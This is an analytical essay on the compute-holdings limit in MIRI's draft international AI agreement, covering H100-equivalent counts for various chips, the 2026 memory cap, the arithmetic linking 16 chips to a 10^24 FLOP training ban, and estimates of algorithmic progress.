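The draft's definition of an H100-equivalent gives two different counts for Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. It defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,840. The two measures agree for an H100, but Rubin is disproportionately fast on 8-bit numbers. It performs 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 64,000, and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, for a score of 140,000. Two Rubin chips therefore count as about 8 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, which is half the limit, but nearly 18 by TPP, which is over it.

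The higher score, which uses the 8-bit speed, seems the right one to use. Nvidia lists that speed as a training speed, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training when they estimate how long a run on 16 H100s would take. Their rule for measuring the size of a training run also takes the higher of two possible counts. The draft does not apply that rule to chips, but it should, because an owner could otherwise choose the lower score and be allowed twice as many chips.

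### Trying the definition on particular cases

Two eight-chip H100 servers in a room total exactly 16 H100-equivalents. They are not a covered cluster, because the definition requires more than 16. The exemption for small sets describes them as having "less than 16", which leaves a set of exactly 16 in neither category, but the definition presumably decides. If a researcher in the same building has a desktop computer with an RTX 5090, and gaming cards count as AI chips, the total is 16.4 and everything in the building needs monitoring. Adding a third server instead brings the total to 24, which is also over the limit.

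A GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that works as one machine. Nvidia gives its 4-bit speed without sparsity as 720,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by four gives a score of 2.88 million, or about 182 H100-equivalents, which is more than 11 times the limit.

A pod of 32 TPU v6e chips is well over the limit. Each of these Google chips performs 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little less than an H100, and the pod scores about 470,000, or 29.7 H100-equivalents. Sixteen chips would come to 14.8 and could stay unmonitored.

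Suppose an animation studio has 40 RTX 5090s for producing film frames and does no AI work. Their combined score is 268,160, or 16.9 H100-equivalents. The draft applies to cards the studio could configure for AI, so using them only for rendering would not exempt it. The studio could get under the limit by giving up three cards, but the ban on splitting a cluster might prevent it from moving them to another office.

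The studio might dispute the arithmetic, because Nvidia's technical paper on the card lists two 16-bit speeds, 419 trillion and 209.5 trillion operations per second, depending on how precisely the card adds up its results. At the slower speed, 75 cards would fit under the limit instead of 37. The draft does not specify which speed to use.

Suppose a university's computer science department has two eight-chip H100 servers, and its physics department has one in a building across the road. Each building is within the limit, but the university's 24 chips together exceed it. If a 100 Gbit/s fibre connection links the buildings, the servers count as one covered cluster under the bandwidth test, even if the two departments have never exchanged a file. With a single 10 Gbit/s connection, the buildings count separately until someone runs one job across all three servers. Upgrading the campus network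 could therefore create a covered cluster without the staff who did the upgrade realising it.

*Broken and surplus chips.* If a laboratory with 16 H100s replaces one that has failed and keeps the old one, it now has 17, because a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The draft forbids the laboratory to destroy the chip without oversight or sell parts from it without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would help here. The draft's paragraph on broken chips has no exception for small owners, so if gaming cards are AI chips, people would need supervision to throw away an old graphics card.

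### Fewer chips as chips get faster

Because the limit is fixed in operations per second, it allows fewer chips as newer models get faster. It allows 16 H100s, seven B200s, four B300s or one Rubin. Even if inspectors used Rubin's lower, 16-bit score, the limit would allow only three Rubins.

The limit ought to work this way, given its purpose. Owners could train the same model in roughly the same time on seven B200s as on 16 H100s, so there is no safety reason to allow more than seven B200s. A limit of 16 chips of any kind would have become much looser without anyone deciding to relax it, since 16 Rubins are about as fast as 141 H100s.

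In practice, the effect is harsher than a gradual decline because Nvidia sells these chips in servers of eight. An owner could keep two H100 servers outside monitoring, but not one B200 server. A B300 server counts as about 27 H100-equivalents and a Rubin server as about 71. Anyone buying new equipment of this type therefore already cannot keep even one complete server unmonitored. The allowance still helps people who have older machines, smaller configurations or consumer cards. A chip 1.9 times as fast as Rubin would exceed the whole limit by itself. Such a chip is not far off, and owners would have to register every one.

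Consumer cards are also improving, but more slowly. The RTX 5090 scores almost three times as high as the RTX 3090, which came out two generations earlier. If the next two generations bring the same improvement, 13 top gaming cards will exceed the limit, compared with 38 today. The H100 is only about 2.4 times as fast as the 5090, a smaller gap than MIRI's comparison with ordinary home computers would suggest.

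The draft would slow this trend because it restricts research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, so most of the shrinkage would happen before the agreement took effect. Nvidia says its Rubin systems are ramping up to full production, so a limit that meant about two servers to people reading the draft in 2025 would mean about one chip to someone buying the newest hardware now.

### Which chips are AI chips?

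These conversions all assume that the chip counts as an AI chip. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex, and Scher and colleagues rely on chip speed rather than define the term themselves. Inspectors could also use speed to work out how long a forbidden training run would take on a given set of chips. They could not work that out from a label such as "data-centre chip", which manufacturers could also change.

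But speed cannot completely replace a definition, because someone still has to decide whether to add a gaming card to the total, whatever its speed. Elsewhere in their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that factory inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the basic operation in neural networks. The RTX 5090 gaming card meets half of this description, because it has the circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, but uses a different kind of memory.

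In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that an agreement has to specify which chip types inspectors track. They analyze only AI accelerators and leave to later research whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Their optimism about controlling chips inside monitored facilities depends partly on this choice, because general-purpose and older chips lack built-in security features.

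*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for exempting consumer gaming cards. It accepts that the top cards are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips and may even be better value for AI work. But it argues that governments and large companies could not use consumer cards at scale without intelligence agencies or inspectors noticing, and that recalling the cards people already own would be impractical. Malicious users could still obtain relatively small amounts of computing power this way, but the paper judges that the benefit of restrictions would probably not justify their administrative cost and effects on trade.

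That argument works well for an agreement concerned with thousands of chips, but it is much weaker for a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which is meant to cover "relatively small amounts". If gaming cards were exempt, a person could own 400 RTX 5090s, equal to about 169 H100s, without registering them, while a neighbour with 17 H100s would have to register. But if gaming cards were included, 38 of them in a shop's stockroom would count as a covered cluster, even if they were still in their boxes.

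An agreement could count consumer cards only when they are installed in machines that work together, and keep the stricter co-location test for data-centre chips. This would exempt shops and blocks of flats but still cover a large room of linked cards. It would also make inspectors rely more on the joint-work test, which is the hardest of the three to check.

### The memory limit added in 2026

In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition. A set of chips is now over the limit if its "computing capacity or accelerator memory" exceeds that of 16 H100s, which for memory is 1,280 GB (16 × 80 GB). MIRI made the change because small linked sites, each below the original limit, could together exceed the limit on training. The amendment did not change the 25 Gbit/s test.

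Exceeding either the speed limit or the memory limit is enough to bring a set under monitoring, so the amendment can only add to the sets monitored. It does not affect two H100 servers, which have exactly 1,280 GB and are still within the limit. A B200 server, with 1.4 terabytes, was already over the speed limit and is now over the memory limit too. The pod of 32 TPUs has only 1,024 GB but is still over the speed limit. The animation studio's 40 RTX 5090s also have exactly 1,280 GB. If the studio won its argument for the slower of the two speeds, adding one more card would still put it over the memory limit.

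The amendment also removes the doubt about how many B300s an owner may keep. The chip is no faster than a B200 at 16-bit precision, so an owner could have used that measure to justify keeping seven, but the memory limit allows only four. The amendment does not remove the doubt about Rubin, because the memory limit allows four Rubins and even the lenient speed measure allows only three.

Of the chips in the table, the memory limit affects the RTX 3090 most, because it is slow by current standards but has as much memory as the RTX 4090. The speed limit allows 111 of them in one place, and the memory limit allows 53. Whether the memory limit covers the RTX 3090 at all depends on the wording. The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would naturally include the memory on a gaming card, but MIRI's explanation of the change refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a specific type that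 the RTX 3090 does not have.

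## Calculating the limit from a ban on large training runs

Once negotiators have agreed which chips count as one holding, they have to decide how many an owner may keep. The natural starting point is the training run they want to prevent. A holdings limit can only slow such a run down, so the right number of chips depends on how slow is slow enough:

chips allowed = training limit ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

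The training limit is in FLOP, and the speed is the chip's peak in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. The time, in seconds, is how long an unmonitored run could last before inspectors found it, the hardware failed or the owner gave up. A regulator who thinks such runs could last longer has to allow fewer chips.

### Two years on 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with 16 H100s and calculating how long a run would take. They assume 50% utilisation and training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at 1,980 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Each chip therefore performs 990 trillion useful operations per second, and all 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, the chips take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, when a developer has to report the run, and two years to reach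 10²⁴, when the run becomes illegal.

Putting two years (63 million seconds) back into the formula gives the limit in the draft: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 6.3 × 10⁷) = 16.

Scher and colleagues call their settings "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic for whoever is doing the training. A regulator should err on this side, because a violator with poor engineers would only take longer. The table shows how much the settings matter.

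| Assumptions | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | H100s allowed if 10²⁴ must take two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation (MIRI) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years | 16 |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit, 30% utilisation | 12 days | 122 days | 3.3 years | 27 |
| 16 H100s, 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 15 days | 146 days | 4.0 years | 32 |
| 16 H100s, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 24 days | 244 days | 6.7 years | 53 |
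| 8 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 15 days | 146 days | 4.0 years | 16 |

Cutting the limit from 16 chips to eight doubles the training time. The time also doubles if the owner of 16 chips has to train at 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit. The effect of choosing a limit of eight chips over 16 is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about how well a cheat would use the hardware.

Under the draft's rules, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so an owner who switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the legal limit sooner without necessarily getting a better model. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Seven B200s, the most allowed under the holdings limit, could perform 10²⁴ 4-bit operations in about a year at 50% utilisation. Whether that is a concern depends on how good a model 4-bit training can produce.

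The two-year training run is the least well-supported assumption in the calculation. Scher and colleagues call a run of that length "somewhat impractical". MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published with the draft in November 2025, adds that it would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected". Neither explains why the calculation should assume two years rather than one. The formula gives a limit of 32 chips for a one-year run and eight for a four-year run.

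The training time could be based on the life of the hardware. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of AI chips at a few years, and if that means four, a run on eight chips would only just finish before they wore out. The time could also be based on the length of the halt, which they think may have to last for decades. Over 20 years, the formula allows 1.6 H100s. By their figures, an owner of 16 chips could finish a banned run in the agreement's third year unless somebody noticed. The limit therefore does little unless the extra time it provides is used to detect such runs.

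### Four reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues give four reasons for putting the line where they do:

- It fits the training limits, because owners of exempt chips could reach 10²² FLOP fairly easily but would find 10²⁴ impractical.
- Training on 16 H100s for a realistic length of time probably poses minimal risk, provided that the agreement also bans research into better methods.
- Few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and nobody would exceed the limit by having "a few old gaming consoles" around.
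- Smaller sets are harder to find, so each reduction in the limit makes it less enforceable.

Only the fit with the training limits produces a specific number, and only after someone has chosen the two years. The low risk of small training runs gives only a vague ceiling. For example, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses an estimate of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the training of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about 13 months to perform that many operations. Believing that models of this kind are harmless is not a reason to prefer 16 chips to 12 or 20.

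The other two reasons each imply a minimum for the limit, and the two minimums are far apart. If a home computer is at most a third of an H100-equivalent, as MIRI estimates, a limit of two or three would spare almost every household. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, which is far more than a hobbyist is likely to have. The difficulty of finding small sets would on its own justify a limit of 100 or more, since Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below that size. But 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 117 days. A limit near 16 is justified only if restricting training takes priority over ease of enforcement, and MIRI concedes in its post on the thresholds that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

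Within the range that remains, 16 looks like a convenient figure, being two standard servers of eight.

The limit does almost nothing to enforce the reporting rule at 10²² FLOP. Any owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could pass that level in just over a week, and inspectors would learn of it only if the owner told them. Making such a run take two years would require a limit of 0.16 H100-equivalents, roughly one RTX 3090 gaming card. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness. They chose 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and they judge that models trained at that scale with 2025 methods have so far been harmless.

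### Why the training limit is 10²⁴

The number of chips allowed is proportional to the training limit. If the training limit were ten times as high, owners could keep ten times as many chips and a banned run would take just as long. The case for allowing 16 chips can therefore be no stronger than the case for a training limit of 10²⁴.

MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and the best-known forecasting tool in the field, "scaling laws", does not help much. These laws are regular relationships that researchers have found between the computation used in training and a model's error in predicting text. A company can use them to predict a large model's error from small experiments. But to tell whether the model can design a weapon or run a research project, somebody would first have to link that error to abilities that matter outside a test. The predictions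 also depend on training methods and data staying the same, and both were improving quickly when MIRI wrote. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible later, if an agreement stopped that progress.

For now, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the correct decision is to brake. It acknowledges that a limit set too low would deprive people of useful AI, but thinks that one set too high would be much worse. It adds that the models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

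The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP rests on a comparison with existing models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe both as near the frontier and only slightly above their limit, though training them took four to five times as much computation as the limit allows. MIRI did not consider the models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, so a limit below these two leaves a margin. MIRI wanted this margin because it imagined an agreement taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would make a 10²⁴ model more capable. The first of those years has now passed, and the version of the paper that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in 2026 keeps both 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 H100s.

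The limit is low by other standards too. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which a small company could afford. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. The MIRI draft would forbid runs above its limit, while those laws impose duties on developers.

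People who share MIRI's caution might still choose a different limit because they want to prevent something else. Someone who fears mass unemployment could want every new model to be weaker than existing ones, since even small improvements might eliminate jobs. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. It hopes that superintelligence is well beyond current models but does not know how far, so it sets the limit below the frontier. It calls this choice "a gamble" that 10²⁴ operations, with the methods available when the agreement begins, are too few to produce a superintelligence. It is also gambling that illicit research after that date will not make 10²² operations enough. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

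### A calculation that allows 64 chips

On a forum where MIRI announced the draft, a commenter argued that a limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs then known used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a rounded 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years for such a run, far longer than any ban would last. Because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter proposed that unmonitored chips should need about 50 years to match them. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be about 64 H100s.

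MIRI replied that the difference between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ largely explains the disagreement. It also recommended using the 8-bit speed, because developers have begun to train at that precision. That change alone would halve the calculated limit from 64 to 32.

The two limits differ by only a factor of four because much larger differences in their inputs partly cancel out. After the tenfold allowance, the commenter's training run is 50 times the size of MIRI's. The commenter's time period of 50 years is 25 times as long as MIRI's two, which reduces the number of chips, and using the 16-bit speed doubles the number, giving 16 × 50 ÷ 25 × 2 = 64. Changing only MIRI's time period to 50 years would lower its limit to 0.64 of an H100, while changing only its training run to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would raise the limit to about 800 H100s.

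The commenter's starting point is reasonable, since MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters here. The tenfold allowance is weaker. Another participant pointed out that methods had improved more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. An agreement that suppressed research might hold progress to a factor of ten, but that is a lot to expect over half a century. Unlike a two-year target, though, a 50-year target deals with patient cheats. A limit of 64 would also fit poorly with the rest of the MIRI draft, because 64 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in six months.

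A third participant noted that 16 chips would not have enough memory for a frontier run. The formula ignores memory, so it makes some runs look easier than they are. A common training method needs around 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB, enough for about 80 billion parameters. But memory is hardly an obstacle to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run's size is usually estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. At the textbook ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ operations would train a model of about 90 billion parameters, slightly too big for the chips. Training 40 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens takes the same number of operations and half the available memory. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers have been moving towards smaller models trained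 on more text anyway, because they are cheaper to run.

### If dangerous training needs very little computing

Another forum commenter raised the opposite objection to MIRI's thresholds. This commenter thought it possible that someone could build a superintelligence with only 10²⁰ FLOP, in which case no government could practically enforce a limit low enough to prevent it. The commenter concluded that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit. One H100 would perform that many operations in 28 hours at MIRI's settings, and an RTX 3090 in a home computer would take just over a week. To make the run take two years, the limit would have to be about one six-hundredth of an H100.

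The comment gives no evidence for 10²⁰, and models trained with a hundred times as much computation have so far seemed harmless. But nobody can show that the figure is wrong. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that modern AIs need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Peter Barnett, who wrote the MIRI draft with three others, accepts the general point in *The Closing Window* (2026). He writes that governing AI through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

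This objection is no reason to prefer a limit of eight chips to 16, or 16 to 64, because if it is right, all three would be thousands of times too high. It applies to holdings limits of any size, and the draft's only answer to it is the ban on research.

### Further training of existing models

A violator would have little reason to spend two years training a model from scratch, because the weights (trained parameters) of gpt-oss-120b are free to download, and 16 H100s would need almost ten years to perform the operations used to train it. The MIRI draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training is meant to stop people from substantially improving such models.

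The post-training limit gives much less protection against runs on exempt chips. The same calculation that gives two years for training a new model shows that 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues give the times for the other two limits when explaining why they chose 16, but not for this one. A holdings limit of eight chips would extend the time to 146 days. Extending it to two years would require a limit of 1.6 H100s, or fewer than four of Nvidia's top gaming cards. If two years is the right delay for training a new model, there should be a good reason for accepting 73 days for post-training.

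Memory is one practical obstacle. Adjusting all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bytes each, would take about 16 terabytes, more than 12 times what 16 H100s have. An owner could add a small number of new parameters and train only those, which needs much less memory but changes the model less. Post-training may also use the hardware less efficiently. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, generating the attempts takes much of the time. At 10% utilisation, reaching 10²³ FLOP would take a year.

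The draft caps each post-training run, but its definitions do not settle whether several runs on the same model count together toward the cap. An owner who stopped at 9 × 10²² FLOP, tested the result and began another run might claim that each run stayed within the limit. Each run would exceed the reporting level of 10²² FLOP, but nobody would be checking runs on exempt hardware.

### Running existing models

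Running a downloaded model involves no training, so a formula based on a training limit cannot determine how many chips are safe. MIRI would let people keep using every model made before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce because, as Scher and colleagues note, checking what people do with a finished model is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

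In August 2026 Barnett still held that running existing models would be allowed "since these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". He defines that phrase broadly, to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Britain's AI Security Institute says some models already speed up AI development. These may meet his definition, though the most capable of them run on the AI companies' own servers. If an open-weight model of similar ability appeared, the reason for exempting small sets of chips would arguably no longer hold.

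Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small sets of chips that could run a dangerous model, either to look for forbidden uses or to check that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

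A limit based on running models would depend mainly on memory, because the chips normally have to hold the whole model. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB. It fits on one H100, so people could run it under any limit above zero. The largest open models need more chips. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model released in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. In the same format, the model needs about 1,400 GB, or 18 H100s. According to a 2026 report in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News, the largest leading Chinese models before Kimi K3 were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. A model of that size needs about 800 GB, or ten H100s.

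MIRI added the cap of 1,280 GB in April 2026 to hinder training across many small sites, but it also usefully prevents any exempt set of chips from holding Kimi K3 in memory, at least at four bits. The original rule counted only speed, so an owner could have held the model on a large enough collection of old gaming cards. Cutting the limit to eight H100s, with 640 GB, would also exclude the 1.6-trillion-parameter models, which may be a better argument for eight than anything in the training arithmetic. The barrier is fragile, however, because owners could compress the models further, or keep part of them in a computer's ordinary memory, which does not count towards the cap, and accept slower answers.

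Sixteen chips can do a fair amount with a model that fits in their memory. Generating one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. If 16 H100s reached a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed, they could produce around 16,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 copies of the model writing at 50 tokens per second each. An AI company can run far more copies than that, but the work of 300 might not be negligible if the model were good at AI research.

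Owners can also get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that rapid growth in the computing used for this reasoning could derail efforts to govern AI through training limits. Ruiloba Portilla, in a MIRI fellowship project, tested the idea on published benchmark results and found it only partly right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is 14, although Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. Either way, extra reasoning can make up for a tenfold difference in training, but only to a point, because the gains levelled off in every period studied. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

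This is mildly reassuring for a holdings limit, because someone with 16 chips who needs 14 times as many tokens for each answer gets a fourteenth as many answers. Relatedly, Ord argues that open-weight models matter less if their best performance requires a lot of computing each time they run.

Ord's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model could reason at length to produce high-quality examples, which its owner could then use to train a better model of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe this loop directly, but found that the cost of running one standard set of tests had been falling by a factor of about 73 per year, which makes such examples much cheaper to produce. The owner of an exempt set could generate the examples and train on them with the same 16 chips, and the training could use 73 days of computing before it reached the limit on post-training.

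## Allowing for better algorithms

Sixteen H100s running as the MIRI draft assumes will always need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but the models those operations can produce become more capable as researchers find methods and data that give the same results with less computation. This is called algorithmic progress, and it means that a limit on a fixed number of chips permits more capable models every year.

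Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly algorithms can improve. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model is more capable but took only about a tenth of the computation to train. On 16 H100s, training the older model would take roughly 16 years and training the newer one about 19 months. The older model's training run was far above the draft's training limit, while the newer one's was slightly below it.

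### How quickly the limit would have to fall

To hold exempt owners at the same level of ability, a regulator would have to divide the limit by each year's improvement:

chips allowed after n years = 16 ÷ (yearly improvement)ⁿ

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s has to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. If it falls tenfold a year, the limit has to drop below two chips after one year and to about a sixth of a chip after two. Faster hardware doesn't change these figures, because chip speed is already included in the limit.

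Progress at this pace also makes the two-year run a poor benchmark. If methods improved threefold in a year, an owner who waited that year before starting could match the result of a two-year run in eight months, finishing four months ahead of someone who had started immediately. If methods improved tenfold, the owner who waited would finish more than nine months ahead.

The training limit loosens in the same way. The largest runs known in late 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit could match them in about 5.7 years (log 500 / log 3), or mid-2031 counting from the draft's publication in November 2025. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take about 2.7 years, or until mid-2028. MIRI thinks that matching the models of 2025 would not in itself be a catastrophe.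 But nobody knows how much more capable than those models an AI would have to be to pose that danger, so the 500-fold gap is the only part of the safety margin that can be quantified.

### Measuring the rate

Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the same number of parameters and amount of text improve performance more each year, and used it to calculate how fast the computation needed for a given level of error had fallen. By their estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. To offset another improvement of that size, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop immediately to about two.

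The frequently used threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and it is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho lists a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached each score between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data came to almost 60-fold. Taking other research into account, Scher expects a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

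Critics replied that the method is fragile, since the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. They suspected that a few wastefully trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without the two most suspected models and got 16-fold and 44-fold, so those models did not explain the result. It is harder to answer the complaint that developers increasingly train models to do well on well-known tests, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

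*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, takes a more statistical approach. Its main estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, and an alternative fit to the data gives 20-fold. A method like Scher's gives a median of tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold. Short intervals between models can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year.

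In early 2026, Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress was tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho is cautious partly because studies of this rate usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. One critic whom Ho cites says that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one published estimate.

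Scher and Ho are also partly measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon someone can reproduce an existing ability with less computation. This is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because a strong model can generate training examples for a weaker one and rivals know that the goal is achievable. For a holdings limit, catch-up is the right measure up to the level of the best models that exist when the agreement starts. Beyond that level, a halt would leave no stronger model to learn from, so owners of small sets of chips would probably progress more slowly. This is less reassuring if the best existing models are already dangerous. In 2025, MIRI thought they were not, but models now do a growing share of AI research.

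### Does someone with 16 chips get the full benefit?

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested reduced it by a combined factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total stayed below a factor of 100, whereas the work of Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

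Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the training run. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they used more computation. They extrapolated it to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Dividing computation better between model size and training text multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which help more in larger runs, account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained much less from algorithmic progress than large ones.

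Under a limit of 16 chips, an owner could still obtain nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale up to 2023. At the MIRI draft's settings, 16 H100s reach 1.3 × 10²² operations in nine and a half days. The small runs in the experiments used around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations, which the same chips would finish in about a second.

Scale dependence would still help in other ways. An improvement that yields gains only in runs of 10²⁵ operations or more is useless to someone who needs two years to reach 10²⁴. That person would also struggle to discover it, because it might look unimpressive in small experiments. A University of Chicago team surveyed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. And if much of the measured progress came from applying a few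 old ideas in ever larger runs, a cap on training would slow that progress even without restrictions on research. Gundlach and colleagues make this point themselves.

But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figures for 2023 rest on an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training and did not test better data, which Ho suspects is responsible for most of the recent gains. Models became more capable in 2025 without much growth in training runs, which is hard to explain by scale alone. In one early case, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Someone with 16 chips could use that technique with any open-weight model.

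*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives the lowest recent estimate, about 1.6-fold progress a year when the data and model size stay fixed. That may be a fair guide to how much new algorithms alone would help an owner of few chips. The table compares what the main estimates imply for the limit.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Limit after one year, starting from 16 H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match 5 × 10²⁶ |
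|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 10 | 13 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 7.6 | 8.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 5.3 | 5.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2.7 | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10-fold | 1.6 | 2.7 years |
| Scher, own expectation | 20-fold | 0.8 | 2.1 years |

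Exempt chips can also do more work with finished models each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Some of that is due to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, but better algorithms account for about threefold.

### The pace in late 2026

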